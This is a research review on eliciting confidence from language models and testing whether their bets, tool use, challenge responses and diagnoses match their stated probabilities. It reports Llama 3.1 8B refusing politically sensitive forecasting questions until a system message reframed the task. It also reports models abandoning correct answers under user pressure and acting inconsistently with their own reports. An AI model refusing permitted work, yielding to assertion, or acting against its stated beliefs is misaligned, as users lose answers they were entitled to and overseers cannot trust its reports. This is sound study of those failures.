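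The bias raises some probabilities more than others. Some wrong answers got close to 0% when presented as the user's but up to 60% when presented as the model's own, which brings their probabilities closer to those of the right answers or above them. An agent that rates a plan it has just written is in the condition that produces overconfidence, so a developer who tested the same model on other people's plans would expect more caution than the agent shows. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues improved calibration in nearly every comparison by presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it.

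*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* gives another reason why confidence in a single claim can mislead. Models tend to be more suggestible, accepting whatever claim the question presents, when they have little information about it. The paper's method asks for the model's confidence in several rival claims separately, then divides each confidence by the total. If a model gives 0.8 to one diagnosis and 0.8 to each of two incompatible alternatives, the total is 2.4 and the corrected confidence in the diagnosis is 0.33. If it gives 0.7 to another patient's diagnosis and 0.1 to each of two alternatives, the corrected confidence is 0.78. The correction therefore reverses which of the two diagnoses has the higher confidence.

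### Numerical scales and probability words

Researchers usually ask for a number from 0 to 100, and models use few of the numbers in that range. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) collected confidence ratings from six models on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. No model used more than 28 of the 101 numbers, and each model's three most common answers made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings. GPT-5.2 gave 95 on 42% of questions and was right on 85% of those, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

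Rounding hides differences between questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro gets about four in five of the questions to which it gives 100 right, but we can't tell from the reported probability which ones those are. Nor could we tell on which questions the model would go ahead and on which it would check first. The coarse differences left after rounding are still useful, and GPT-5.2's reported probabilities had an AUROC of 0.88.

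Dai and Wang also varied the scale. They scored each version by metacognitive efficiency, which measures how well confidence separates right from wrong answers relative to the model's performance on the task, with 1 as the ideal. Every model did best on a scale from 0 to 20. Compared with a scale from 0 to 100, it raised efficiency from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse. On a scale from 60 to 100, the models' answers bunched near the top, and GPT-5.2's efficiency fell to 0.69. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of each model's answers fell clearly outside the permitted range.

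Shorter scales don't always help. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave four models word problems in which Bayes' theorem fixes the correct probability, and asked for answers on scales ending at 100, 13 or 15. The average error rose by 7 to 12 percentage points on the two short scales, even though the models stopped repeating percentages from the problem's text. On the usual scale, they had done so in 31% of responses to problems that used percentages. Unfamiliar endpoints may explain why these results differ from Dai and Wang's. Converting a probability to thirteenths takes arithmetic that converting to twentieths mostly doesn't, and Dai and Wang's models also did worse on a scale from 0 to 73.

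Words are less precise than numbers but more natural in conversation. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of eleven expressions, and compared the results with a summary of 20 studies of people. The models' average ordering of the expressions matched the human one, but models tended to give higher numbers than people, except for fixed points such as "impossible" and "certain". Models put "possible" at about 51, compared with 37 for people, and they also disagreed with each other most on this expression.

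If a model always interprets "unlikely" as a probability a few points higher than people do, a single conversion table would correct the difference, although eleven expressions can still separate cases into at most eleven groups. An expression's meaning can also change from case to case. Petridis and colleagues cite an experiment by Belem and colleagues in which models interpreted the same expression as a higher probability when it accompanied a statement they treated as true. A fixed table cannot correct for this effect, which can also change how cases are ranked.

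They also asked a model to name a word for a number and then, in a fresh query, to give a number for that word. Most models returned a number close to the original, but a few did no better than chance. In early trials, some models reversed the scale, giving higher numbers to less likely events, until the prompt stated what each end meant. Averaging over many cases can hide this mistake, even though it reverses the ranking of every case it affects.

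### Rewording the question

Jhang compared positive and negative wording on problems that have the same answer either way. Suppose 60% of people belong to group A and 40% to group B, and the question asks how likely a random person is to succeed. One version gives success rates of 35% and 55%, the other failure rates of 65% and 45%. The answer is 43% in both. When four models, none of them a leading closed model, had to reply with a single number, their answers to the two versions differed by 9 percentage points on average. If some descriptions used success rates and others failure rates, a model could easily rank two cases in the wrong order when their probabilities are less than 9 points apart.

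The format of the reply changed how much the wording mattered. Jhang compared four requests on the same models, with all results in percentage points:

| Request | Average error on Bayesian problems | Gap between positive and negative wording |
|---|---|---|
| One number | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Arithmetic steps, then one number | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Five estimates, averaged | 7.8 | 0.2 |
| Five estimates with weights, averaged | 10.5 | 4.0 |

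Averaging several estimates from one person often improves accuracy. With these models, asking for five estimates nearly removed the effect of wording but made the Bayesian answers worse. Asking for weights as well made both results worse, because the request changed what the models wrote. When Jhang ignored the weights in the last row and took a plain average of the same five estimates, the results moved by less than 0.1 points.

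Jhang also ran a larger preregistered study on newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some of its 45 tests compared five weighted estimates with a single number, and others looked for known human biases in the ordinary format. Eleven tests confirmed an effect in some direction, but only one effect, in the open model gpt-oss-120b, was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had declared worth caring about. The model had been told that an event had happened, so the correct probability was 100%. Asking for five estimates moved its answer about 10 points further from 100%. The same request moved Claude Sonnet 5.5's answer about 4 points closer.

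Small changes in wording still shifted the newest models' answers slightly. In one task, the prompt revealed how a story ended and asked how likely that ending had looked beforehand. Removing an instruction to ignore the outcome raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers by 3.9 points and those of Gemini 3.8 Flash, at its higher reasoning setting, by 0.9. When a prompt included a number described as the output of an unrelated random generator, the small model Qwen3-8B's estimates of quantities moved almost in proportion to it, while those of the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 hardly moved.

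Ordinary paraphrases affect some methods more than others. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, phrased 1,500 factual questions in two ways and gave them to a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. Between phrasings, sampling confidence changed by 0.16 on average and verbalized probability by only 0.025, but the verbalized numbers were nearly all close to 1, so they had little room to change. Sampling confidence came from 16 answers per question, and Matta and colleagues attribute its changes to drawing new answers for each phrasing, so some of the 0.16 is chance. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tests a wider set of methods and finds that those with good calibration or ranking on one prompt often give confidence that is not robust to rewording, or that stays the same when the answer changes.

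Dai and Wang found that telling GPT-5.2 to act as a well-calibrated forecaster made a negligible difference to its metacognitive efficiency, and that swapping the labels at the two ends of the scale lowered it slightly. Metacognitive efficiency measures how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, so either change could also have shifted the overall level of reported confidence without affecting the score.

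### Reasoning before the number

In Jhang's problems, writing out the arithmetic cut the error from 5.1 points to 0.8. But *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reports that on ordinary exam questions, reasoning step by step before choosing an option raised the token probability of the model's choice, and raised it most when the choice was wrong. This narrows the gap in probability between right and wrong answers, so it could distort how the probabilities rank answers as well as how high they are.

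The two results concern different probabilities. Jhang's models calculated the probability of an event from figures in the prompt, a task where careful steps lead to the right figure. The exam study measured the probability of an answer letter after the model had written a paragraph arguing for it, when that letter is nearly certain to follow whether or not the argument is sound. The exam study used mostly small open models, with GPT-4o as the strongest, so it doesn't show how models trained to reason at length would behave.

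To predict a decision, an evaluator must choose whether to elicit the probability before or after the agent reasons, and no benchmark settles which is better. An agent that reasons for a page before acting may settle on an answer it was unsure of at the start. A probability elicited before the reasoning would then understate how firmly the agent will act, while one elicited afterward may be near 1 whichever option the reasoning led to.

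### When no usable number comes back

Some replies contain no usable probability. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models 254 yes/no questions from Manifold Markets, a forecasting site where people bet play money, and specified an exact format for the final line of each reply. On the main set of 208 questions, Douven's program could not read a probability in 88% of Gemini Flash's first replies and 66% of Gemini Pro's, because the models formatted their replies freely. A follow-up message asking for the number in the required format recovered most of these. Llama 3.1 8B at first refused 23% of the questions, on politically sensitive subjects, but mostly complied once a system message described the task as an academic calibration exercise. After the retries, 12 of the 3,120 queries on the main set still had no usable number.

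These repairs have a drawback that the final count does not show. Gemini Flash gives its number in a second message, after its own first reply, so the context differs from that of a number given at once. But dropping the refusals instead would have limited Douven's results for Llama to its forecasts on uncontroversial questions. Kim and Kang had this problem when they repeated their test with a scale from 0 to 100. They kept only replies with the expected label, which left 26% of the replies from one of their five models.

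Missing probabilities bias a comparison with decisions if the model is also likely to act differently in the cases where it gives none. For example, a model may refuse to estimate the chance of a political event but still draft a plan that depends on it. A study that drops refusals leaves this case out of the comparison.

### Whether answers to related questions agree

Probabilities that describe one set of beliefs have to fit together. For any two statements A and B,

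$$P(A) + P(B) = P(A \text{ and } B) + P(A \text{ or } B).$$

The probabilities of two events should add up to the probability of both plus the probability of at least one. If a model gives 0.6 to rain tomorrow, 0.5 to wind, 0.3 to both and 0.9 to at least one, the first sum is 1.1 and the second is 1.2, so no single set of beliefs could have produced all four numbers. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), whom Jhang cites, tested identities of this kind and found that language models violate them, though larger models do so by less. Incoherent probabilities can still track what a model does, but when related answers conflict, a researcher has to know which of them, if any, the model would use. *Belief Coherence in Probabilistic Decision Making* (2026) therefore treats tests of the probability axioms as less informative than tests that involve choices.

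In the MMLU experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, exactly one of four options was correct, so a model's confidence in the four should have added up to 100%. The average total was between 135% and 243%, depending on the method, when the options appeared in the user's message, and between 198% and 315% when they appeared as the model's own answers. Dividing each number by the question's total makes the four add up to 100% and preserves their ranking, but it can change how answers to different questions rank against each other, because the totals differ.

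People often judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts, an error called the conjunction fallacy. Jhang describes a man who hikes every weekend and keeps a list of the birds he has seen, and asks how likely he is to both drive a long-haul truck and belong to a birdwatching club. He can't be more likely to do both than to drive a truck. On average, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, at its higher setting, correctly rated the combination below the less likely part. Relative to that part, four recent configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol, rated the combination 2 to 3 points lower when all the questions came in one prompt than when each came in its own conversation. Seeing the questions together may have helped the models keep their answers consistent. In deployment, related questions tend to come up at different times, which is closer to the separate conversations.

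Matta and colleagues tested whether a model is at least as confident when a question is made easier. They used questions that take two steps, such as where the director of a certain film was born. If the prompt supplies the director's name, only the second step remains, so the question should be easier. The model's sampling confidence was lower on the easier question in 31% of cases. The figure was 4.9% for verbalized and token probabilities, but almost all of those were close to 1, so they could barely differ between the two versions.

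The 31% probably overstates the incoherence. With 16 answers per question, the share that agree can easily differ by 0.15 between two questions by chance. Some reversals may also be reasonable. A model might assign high probabilities to Ann having directed the film and to Ann having been born in Paris. If the prompt then states that Bob was the director, and the model has little information about Bob, its confidence about the director's birthplace should fall. Its probabilities are consistent in this case, even though it was wrong about the director.

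Still, Matta and colleagues found that standard training on human feedback, and reasoning before the answer, made a model's confidence more useful but not more coherent. In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, another version of the same work, Matta, Naphade and Zou also train against incoherence directly. They penalize a model when its probabilities would let an opponent assemble a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses the model money whatever happens. This reduced incoherence more than training the model to predict its own correctness did, including on kinds of questions outside the training data.

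A good result on such a test can also be uninformative. Mohammad and Hasan, in *Coherence Under Commitment*, point out that a model that supports neither a statement nor its negation never contradicts itself but is useless, so they score decisiveness together with consistency. A model that is certain of everything, like the one in the two-step test, passes some coherence checks just as easily.

Even the same question asked repeatedly can produce a trend. *From Drift to Coherence* has a model write a sequence of answers to one multiple-choice question, each with the earlier ones in view. Since these answers are the model's own guesses and bring no news, its probabilities shouldn't move in a predictable direction. Early in the sequence they drift, and after enough repetitions they settle. Which of the two a short quiz-style prompt measures matters for an agent that returns to the same question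 many times, because the prompt catches the model before it has settled. (Yamin and colleagues apply a related test, which averages a model's probabilities over possible answers to a further question.)

New evidence should move a probability by a definite amount. Bayes' theorem says that for two hypotheses $c_1$ and $c_2$ and evidence $x$,

$$\log\frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)} = \log\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}.$$

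Under Bayes' theorem, the change in the log-odds between two hypotheses should equal the log of how many times more probable the evidence is under the first than under the second. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) measured all of these quantities as token probabilities in base models with up to about 15 billion parameters. For example, it compared how likely a model was to continue "My favourite author is" with Jane Austen or with William Shakespeare, before and after the speaker mentioned a preference for social observers. It also measured the probability the model gave to that remark when the speaker was a fan of each author.

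Across 6,460 such comparisons, the correlation between the actual change and the change that Bayes' theorem requires was 0.74 for the largest Qwen model and 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2. Every model updated too little. The Qwen model's log-odds changed by about half as much as they should have, so where correct updating would raise a probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the model would typically raise it to about 0.67. Scaling up every update by the same factor would not fix them all, because the model moved in the wrong direction in about a quarter of the comparisons.

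Other tests give a more favorable picture, partly because they are easier. All six of Jhang's configurations, down to Qwen3-8B, answered Bayesian problems with clearly laid-out figures so accurately that Jhang dropped the planned tests for base-rate neglect. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares the updated probabilities of GPT-4o and Claude with those implied by their earlier answers, and finds a close match. However, in at least 95% of cases the models' answers treated the evidence as impossible under one hypothesis, which makes the other certain and leaves almost nothing to calculate. The first version of Pal and colleagues' paper, by contrast, reported differences of up to 30% between stated and correctly updated probabilities.

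So a model can do the calculation when the prompt supplies the figures and still fail to apply it to its own expectations. Imran and colleagues came closest to measuring those expectations, but they say it is unclear whether such token probabilities correspond to the beliefs a model acts on.

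## Experiments with bets, tool calls and user challenges

Pal and colleagues tested whether models act on the probabilities they report. They asked models to bet on future events, to choose between answering a question and looking it up, and to respond to a user who told them they were wrong. Their paper, *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, first appeared in November 2025, and they added the lookup test in a 2026 revision.

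They used seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small). For the bets, they elicited token and verbalized probabilities. For the user challenges, they used token probabilities and, for the three open models, sampling confidence, which was too expensive to collect for the others. All seven models are now old, but several 2026 experiments tested newer ones on similar decisions.

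### Bets on future events

In each bet, Yes has a price $q$ and No has a price $1-q$. A dollar bet on Yes returns $1/q$ dollars if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A bettor who gives the event a probability of $p$ therefore expects these profits per dollar:

$$\text{Yes: } \frac{p}{q} - 1 \qquad\qquad \text{No: } \frac{1-p}{1-q} - 1.$$

Yes is the better side when $p$ is above the price, and No when it is below. The right amount to bet depends on the utility function. With linear utility, where every dollar is worth the same, the bettor should stake everything on the better side. With logarithmic utility, where each further dollar is worth less, the best stake on Yes is a fraction of the bettor's capital known as the Kelly criterion:

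$$f^{*} = \frac{p-q}{1-q}.$$

As a warm-up, Pal and colleagues gave each model $100 to bet on a fair coin, with heads priced at 0.25. A bettor with linear utility should put all $100 on heads, for an expected return of $200. With logarithmic utility the fraction is 0.25/0.75, so the bettor should put about $33 on heads. Most of the models bet correctly, which suggests that they understood the task. (The prompt included a mistake of its own. One of its two worked examples recommended $13.3 on No where the Kelly criterion gives $40.)

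The real bets were on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that opened after the models' training data ended. One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027, at a price of 0.454 for Yes. Pal and colleagues compared each bet with the best bet given the probability the model had reported separately. No model chose the same side as the best bet more than 79% of the time under any combination of elicitation method and utility function, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side in a majority of bets. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were on average further from the best bet than a bet of zero would have been.

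In that last comparison, a model could do worse than betting nothing just by betting too much on the right side. If the best bet is $8 on Yes, a model that bets $25 on Yes misses by $17, while betting nothing misses by $8. The share of bets on the right side doesn't depend on bet size, so it is better evidence of a belief–action gap.

### What counts as the wrong side

The abstract of the first version says that models often don't bet in the same direction as their beliefs. The paper counts a bet as consistent if it is on the side that offers better odds than the model's own probability, which may not be the side the model considers likelier. Suppose a model gives an event 80% and the price is 90%. By the model's estimate, each dollar on Yes returns 89 cents on average and each dollar on No returns $2, so the model should bet No. If it bets Yes because the event will probably happen, the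 bet counts as inconsistent, even though the model is relying on its reported probability. The coin toss can't reveal this mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is likelier than the other.

Something like this probably contributed to the worst results. Random noise can lower the share of correct sides to 50% but not below it, so a model that is clearly below 50% must have some systematic tendency. A model that always backed the likelier outcome would choose the wrong side whenever its reported probability and the price were on the same side of 50% and its report was closer to 50%. If the model's forecasts were more cautious than the market's, this could happen on most questions. Another possible cause is a habit of betting Yes, which the prompt may have encouraged, since its only worked example was a bet of $18.3 on Yes. Each model's choices of side under the two utility functions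 were highly correlated, at around 85 to 90%. Pal and colleagues conclude that the models' bets are consistent with each other, if not with their reports, but a simple habit would produce the same correlation.

The token probabilities are also a problem because they come from a one-letter answer, T or F. A model that believes T has a 30% chance of being correct should answer F every time, which would put the token probability of T near zero. At a price of 10%, the model should bet Yes based on its belief, but No based on its token probability. Verbalized probabilities avoid this problem, but the models did not reach 80% with those either.

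One might also object that the betting prompt showed a market price and the belief question didn't. A reasonable forecaster who sees the price will often move toward it. If the forecaster keeps a weight of $w$ on its own estimate, its new probability is $p' = wp + (1-w)q$, and so

$$p' - q = w\,(p - q).$$

As long as $w$ is above zero, the new probability is on the same side of the price as the old one. With logarithmic utility, a model that reported 0.7 at a price of 0.454 should bet $45 on Yes. If its probability moved halfway to the price, it should bet about $23. So updating on the price can explain a smaller bet on Yes, but not a switch to No.

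The exception is a model that fully adopts the market price as its own probability. Both sides of the bet then look equally good, and because the prompt required a bet, something else had to determine the model's choice. According to the first version of the paper, the prompt presented the market as fair and free of arbitrage, which gives a model good reason to trust the price. The revised paper's prompt instead says that the market "is inefficient and may not reflect the true odds", which should make this less of a concern.

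Noise in the reports matters more when a report is close to the price. If a model's probability varies around 0.5 with the standard deviation of about 0.1 that Yamin and colleagues measured, it will fall below a price of 0.454 in about a third of conversations, and the model will then have good reason to bet No. A mismatch between report and bet is much stronger evidence of inconsistency when the report is 0.8 and the price is 0.4.

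Some mismatches could also come from misreading the models' replies. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), two small models seemed to act against their stated conclusions 26% and 22% of the time when a program extracted those conclusions from free text. The program had often mistaken an option the model mentioned and then rejected for its conclusion. When the models had to mark their decision with a tag, the rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. Pal and colleagues prescribed a format for the coin-toss bet, but their example Metaculus prompt asks for a concrete bet without specifying a format.

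### Newer models at the World Cup

Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. Before each match, the model searched the web, then gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss together with a virtual bet of up to $100. The forecasts were nearly interchangeable, with all four models favoring the same outcome in 92% of matches, but the bets were very different:

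| Model | Bets placed | Share against the market favorite | Correlation of stake with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 104 | 5% | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | 14% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | 36% | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | 58% | −0.20 |

The last column does not measure consistency, because the best stake depends on the gap between the model's probability and the price, and a confident forecast can have a small gap. With logarithmic utility, a model that gives an outcome 30% at a price of 20% should stake $12.50, while one that gives an outcome 80% at a price of 78% should stake $9. Ding and colleagues explain that Claude staked more on low-confidence bets against the market, which it considered good value. Claude lost 18% of the money it staked, so its judgments of value were poor, but in theory, someone who trusted those judgments should bet this way.

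Grok's record looks less consistent by the same standard. The bookmakers' margin was about 5%, so an outcome with a fair probability of 60% had a price of around 63%. All four models' forecasts were very close to the market's, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 for the first-listed team. Grok bet on every match, though there must have been many where no bet looked profitable by its own forecasts. It made a 10% profit, mostly by backing favorites in a tournament where favorites did well. Ding and colleagues did not count how often each model chose the side its forecast favored at the offered price, so their results can't be compared directly with the 79% ceiling.

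### Choosing whether to search

For their second test, Pal and colleagues used 400 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, such as which sport other than football Jim Brown excelled in at Syracuse University. They first elicited the model's confidence without mentioning any tool. Then they asked each question again, offered a search tool that "will give you reliably correct answers", and told the model to use it only if unsure.

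Searching carried no penalty, so always searching would maximize accuracy. The instruction was the only reason not to search, and it set no confidence cutoff, so Pal and colleagues required only that a model search less often when it is more confident.

To score this, they sorted the questions by confidence into ten groups of equal size and calculated how often the model answered without searching in each group. They then ranked the groups once by confidence and once by this rate, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation:

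$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n = 10$ and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of group $i$. A score of +1 means that the rate rises with confidence at every step, and −1 means that it falls at every step.

Because the score uses only ranks, it does not measure how much behavior changes with confidence. A model whose rate rises from 50% to 59% across the ten groups scores +1, as does one whose rate rises from 5% to 95%. A single group can also change the score a lot. If nine groups are in perfect order but the most confident group has the lowest rate, the score falls from 1 to 0.45. If confidence had no relation to behavior, scores would still vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.33, so a score of 0.3 on one dataset is weak evidence that the two are related.

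Pal and colleagues found that models did not reliably search when their confidence was low. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports a more detailed experiment on seven newer open models, which could either answer each of 2,291 multiple-choice questions or consult an expert. The experiment separates whether a model asks for help more often when it is less confident from how often it asks overall. The prompt stated the expert's accuracy and the score penalty for asking, in 54 different combinations. The researchers measured confidence beforehand from token probabilities, using a prompt that didn't mention the expert.

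All seven models asked for help more often when their confidence was lower. When waiting carried no penalty, they asked on 38% to 98% of the questions in the least confident tenth and on 0% to 52% of those in the most confident tenth. You et al. found the same relation on TriviaQA with verbalized confidence, in all seven models whose confidence varied.

The point penalties had much less effect than they should have. A right answer earned one point, whether it came from the model or the expert. At the highest penalty for waiting, 1.5 points, a model that asked the expert scored at most −0.5, while a model that answered on its own scored at least zero. The seven models still asked on 21% to 94% of trials. In a simpler version with 46 models, including GPT-6 Sol, 16 clearly asked more than half the time at this penalty. With no penalties, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95%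 should have increased the request rate by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual changes ranged from −4 to +6.

A developer who knew one of these models' confidence on each question could predict fairly well which questions it would be more likely to ask about, but would need to observe the model under the actual prompt to predict how often it would ask. You et al. turned off reasoning in the seven models, and the gap might well be smaller in models that work out the scores before choosing.

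### Standing by an answer

In the third test, a model answers a question and a simulated user replies with something like "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect". If confidence guides behavior, the model should keep its confident answers more often than its uncertain ones. Pal and colleagues calculated the same rank correlation as before, but between confidence and the share of answers the model kept. They used SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA (graduate-level science), GSM-Symbolic (school mathematics) and a set of questions about the output of computer code.

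| Model | Token probability, average | Token probability, lowest dataset | Sampling confidence, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | 0.76 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.76 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | 0.40 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | −0.17 | – |
| Mistral Small | 0.42 | −0.47 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | −0.89 | 0.59 |

Most averages are moderately positive, but a model's score on one dataset is often a poor predictor of its score on another. Llama scored 0.99 on school mathematics and −0.89 on SimpleQA, where it was more likely to abandon answers with higher token probability. The SimpleQA result is too extreme to be chance. When confidence was measured by sampling instead, Llama's SimpleQA score was +0.64, so whether the same behavior looks consistent with the model's confidence depends on how one measures confidence.

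A high score also doesn't mean that a model is much more likely to keep right answers than wrong ones. GPT-4o mini had the highest average but kept right answers only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the lower averages, and its difference was 34 points. Gemini's choices seem to have contained information about correctness that its token probability did not, which would be a failure of sufficiency. However, the challenge may have prompted Gemini to work through the problem again, which would tend to confirm right answers and expose wrong ones, whatever its initial confidence.

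How a model responds to a challenge depends heavily on how much it can write before its final answer. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged four open models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied the length of the reply. When Qwen3-4B could write at most 96 tokens before its final answer, it corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%. Its confidence in its first answer was the same in both cases, so no rule based on that confidence alone could predict both results.

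Confidence did help predict which right answers the models would abandon, with AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.80 in the six runs where Lee tested this. But Qwen3-4B abandoned 11% of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%, and OLMo-2 7B, another open model, abandoned 13%. The relation was weaker in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), an experiment on pressure from other speakers' assertions. The median AUROC there for predicting a change from a right answer to a wrong one was about 0.62, and results ranged from below chance to about 0.9 across models and datasets.

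Asking a model for its confidence again after the challenge doesn't necessarily help. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images, including GPT-5.6 Luna. Three identical assertions could make a model abandon a right answer, and it would then report almost the same confidence in the wrong one. No model's average confidence changed by more than 0.08 in any condition.

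### What predicts consistency

Developers often choose models by their benchmark scores, so Pal and colleagues checked whether accurate or well-calibrated models also act more consistently. Across models, consistency had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with task performance and only 0.17 with calibration. For some measures, the correlation with calibration was negative. In the first version, models with better-calibrated token probabilities made bets further from their reports, with a correlation of −0.46 under linear utility.

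These correlations are imprecise. With seven models, a single rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and for sampling confidence there were only three models. The difference between 0.51 and 0.17 is therefore weak evidence that performance is the better predictor. Still, there was little reason to expect calibration to predict the scores for searching and for standing by an answer, because those scores, like AUROC, depend only on the order of the probabilities.

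The comparison between elicitation methods shows the same separation:

| Method | Average ECE (lower is better) | Average consistency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.428 | 0.472 |
| Verbalized probability | 0.127 | 0.361 |
| Sampling confidence | 0.117 | 0.614 |

Token probabilities were by far the worst calibrated, but they matched behavior better than verbalized probabilities did. Sampling confidence was best on both calibration and consistency with behavior, but its consistency figure averages only the three open models in the challenge test. On that test, token probabilities averaged 0.41 for the same models, still behind sampling confidence. Sampling's lead came mainly from Llama, and token probabilities did better for Gemma.

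Pal and colleagues also tried to improve consistency in the challenge test by adding a line to the system prompt of the three open models. One such line, which asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage at the end of each response, raised the score based on sampling confidence by 0.19 on average. About two-thirds of the total gain came from GPQA, and the average gain on the other three datasets was 0.08. Llama and Gemma had started near zero on GPQA, and their scores there rose under every added line, including one that asked only for short answers without step-by-step reasoning. The request for a percentage may therefore have contributed little to the GPQA gain. With token probabilities, the same request changed the average score by only 0.01.

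In the first version, they also altered the models' internal activity by adding a pattern that distinguished cases where the model kept its answer from cases where it changed it. This raised Mistral's score on GPQA from −0.47 to 0.46. The evaluation included the 30% of questions they had used to find the pattern and choose its strength, so the gain on new questions may be smaller.

### Poor elicitation or no stable belief

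Pal and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. The model may have a belief that guides its actions, but the elicitation methods measure that belief badly. Or it may have no stable belief to keep its reports and actions consistent, so each prompt produces a new probability. A developer would respond to the first by looking for a better way to elicit probabilities. If the second is right, no quiz-style prompt will reliably predict the model's decisions, and the developer has to test the model in the setting where it will work.

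Llama's opposite scores on SimpleQA favor poor elicitation as the explanation, since the behavior was the same and only the measure of confidence changed. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also supports this explanation. The six open models it tested called tools far too often. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 tasks that most models can solve without any. But a simple probe of the models' internal activity before they began to reply could predict which tasks they would fail without a tool, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96.

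Sun and colleagues conclude that the models know when they need a tool and fail to act on it. The probe's AUROC stayed at 0.83 or higher among tasks of the same difficulty level, so it can't have relied only on obvious features of hard tasks, such as very large numbers or invented names. Using the probe to choose an opening sentence for the model's reply, such as a statement that it can solve the task directly, cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%. So the models had useful information that they didn't use in their decisions, although this doesn't show that the information was a belief in any richer sense.

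A model could also have a stable, well-measured belief and still choose badly because it can't work out what the belief implies. You and colleagues tested this with numerical problems that stated the model's chance of being right, an expert's accuracy and the penalty for asking the expert. The seven models could almost always tell which of two numbers was larger, yet they chose the option with the higher expected score only 59% to 69% of the time. Always choosing the same option would have been right 50% of the time. When the prompt gave both expected scores, the models chose correctly 83% to 99.7% of the time. The step they had been missing was a subtraction, and the Metaculus bets required considerably more. Declining to answer a question requires less, which may partly explain why Kumaran and colleagues, and several later studies of simple decisions, found closer agreement between confidence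 and action.

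## Experiments that pair probabilities with one-shot decisions

Four studies from 2026, mostly on medical cases, test whether a model acts on its probabilities. The model reads a description of a case and reports how likely some event is. Then, in a separate conversation, it makes one choice that depends on the same event. It sees no market price, and no user argues with it. For the strongest models, an observer who has already seen how the model chooses in similar cases can predict most of its choices from one reported probability. The studies aren't fully independent, since Bryan Wilder of Carnegie Mellon University is an author of all four and two of them use the same datasets.

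### Four diagnosis tasks

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues tested sufficiency and monotonicity on four diagnostic tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes or prediabetes, fever in children, and colic in crying infants. They took the heart cases from hospital records and the diabetes cases from a US telephone survey, and generated the pediatric cases from probability models that a specialist had built. They gave 200 cases per task to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, and asked each question five times.

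The patient descriptions are short. One describes a hospitalized man aged 50 to 69 whose heart tracing shows a prolonged QRS duration, a sign of slow electrical conduction. One prompt asked for the probability of disease. Another, in a fresh context, asked whether the model could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. If the model said it could not make a decision, Yamin and colleagues counted that as a deferral, so the model could diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer.

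Sufficiency failed in all 16 combinations of model and task, because the action contained information about the outcome that the reported probability left out. To measure how much, Yamin and colleagues trained one random forest (a prediction method that averages many decision trees) to predict the outcome from the reported probability alone, and another to predict it from both the probability and the action. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the squared error, and the results of two tests described below.

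| Model | Error reduction from adding the action | Average monotonicity statistic | Change in report under a scoring-rule prompt | Ordinary variation in report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.063 | 0.070 | 0.089 |
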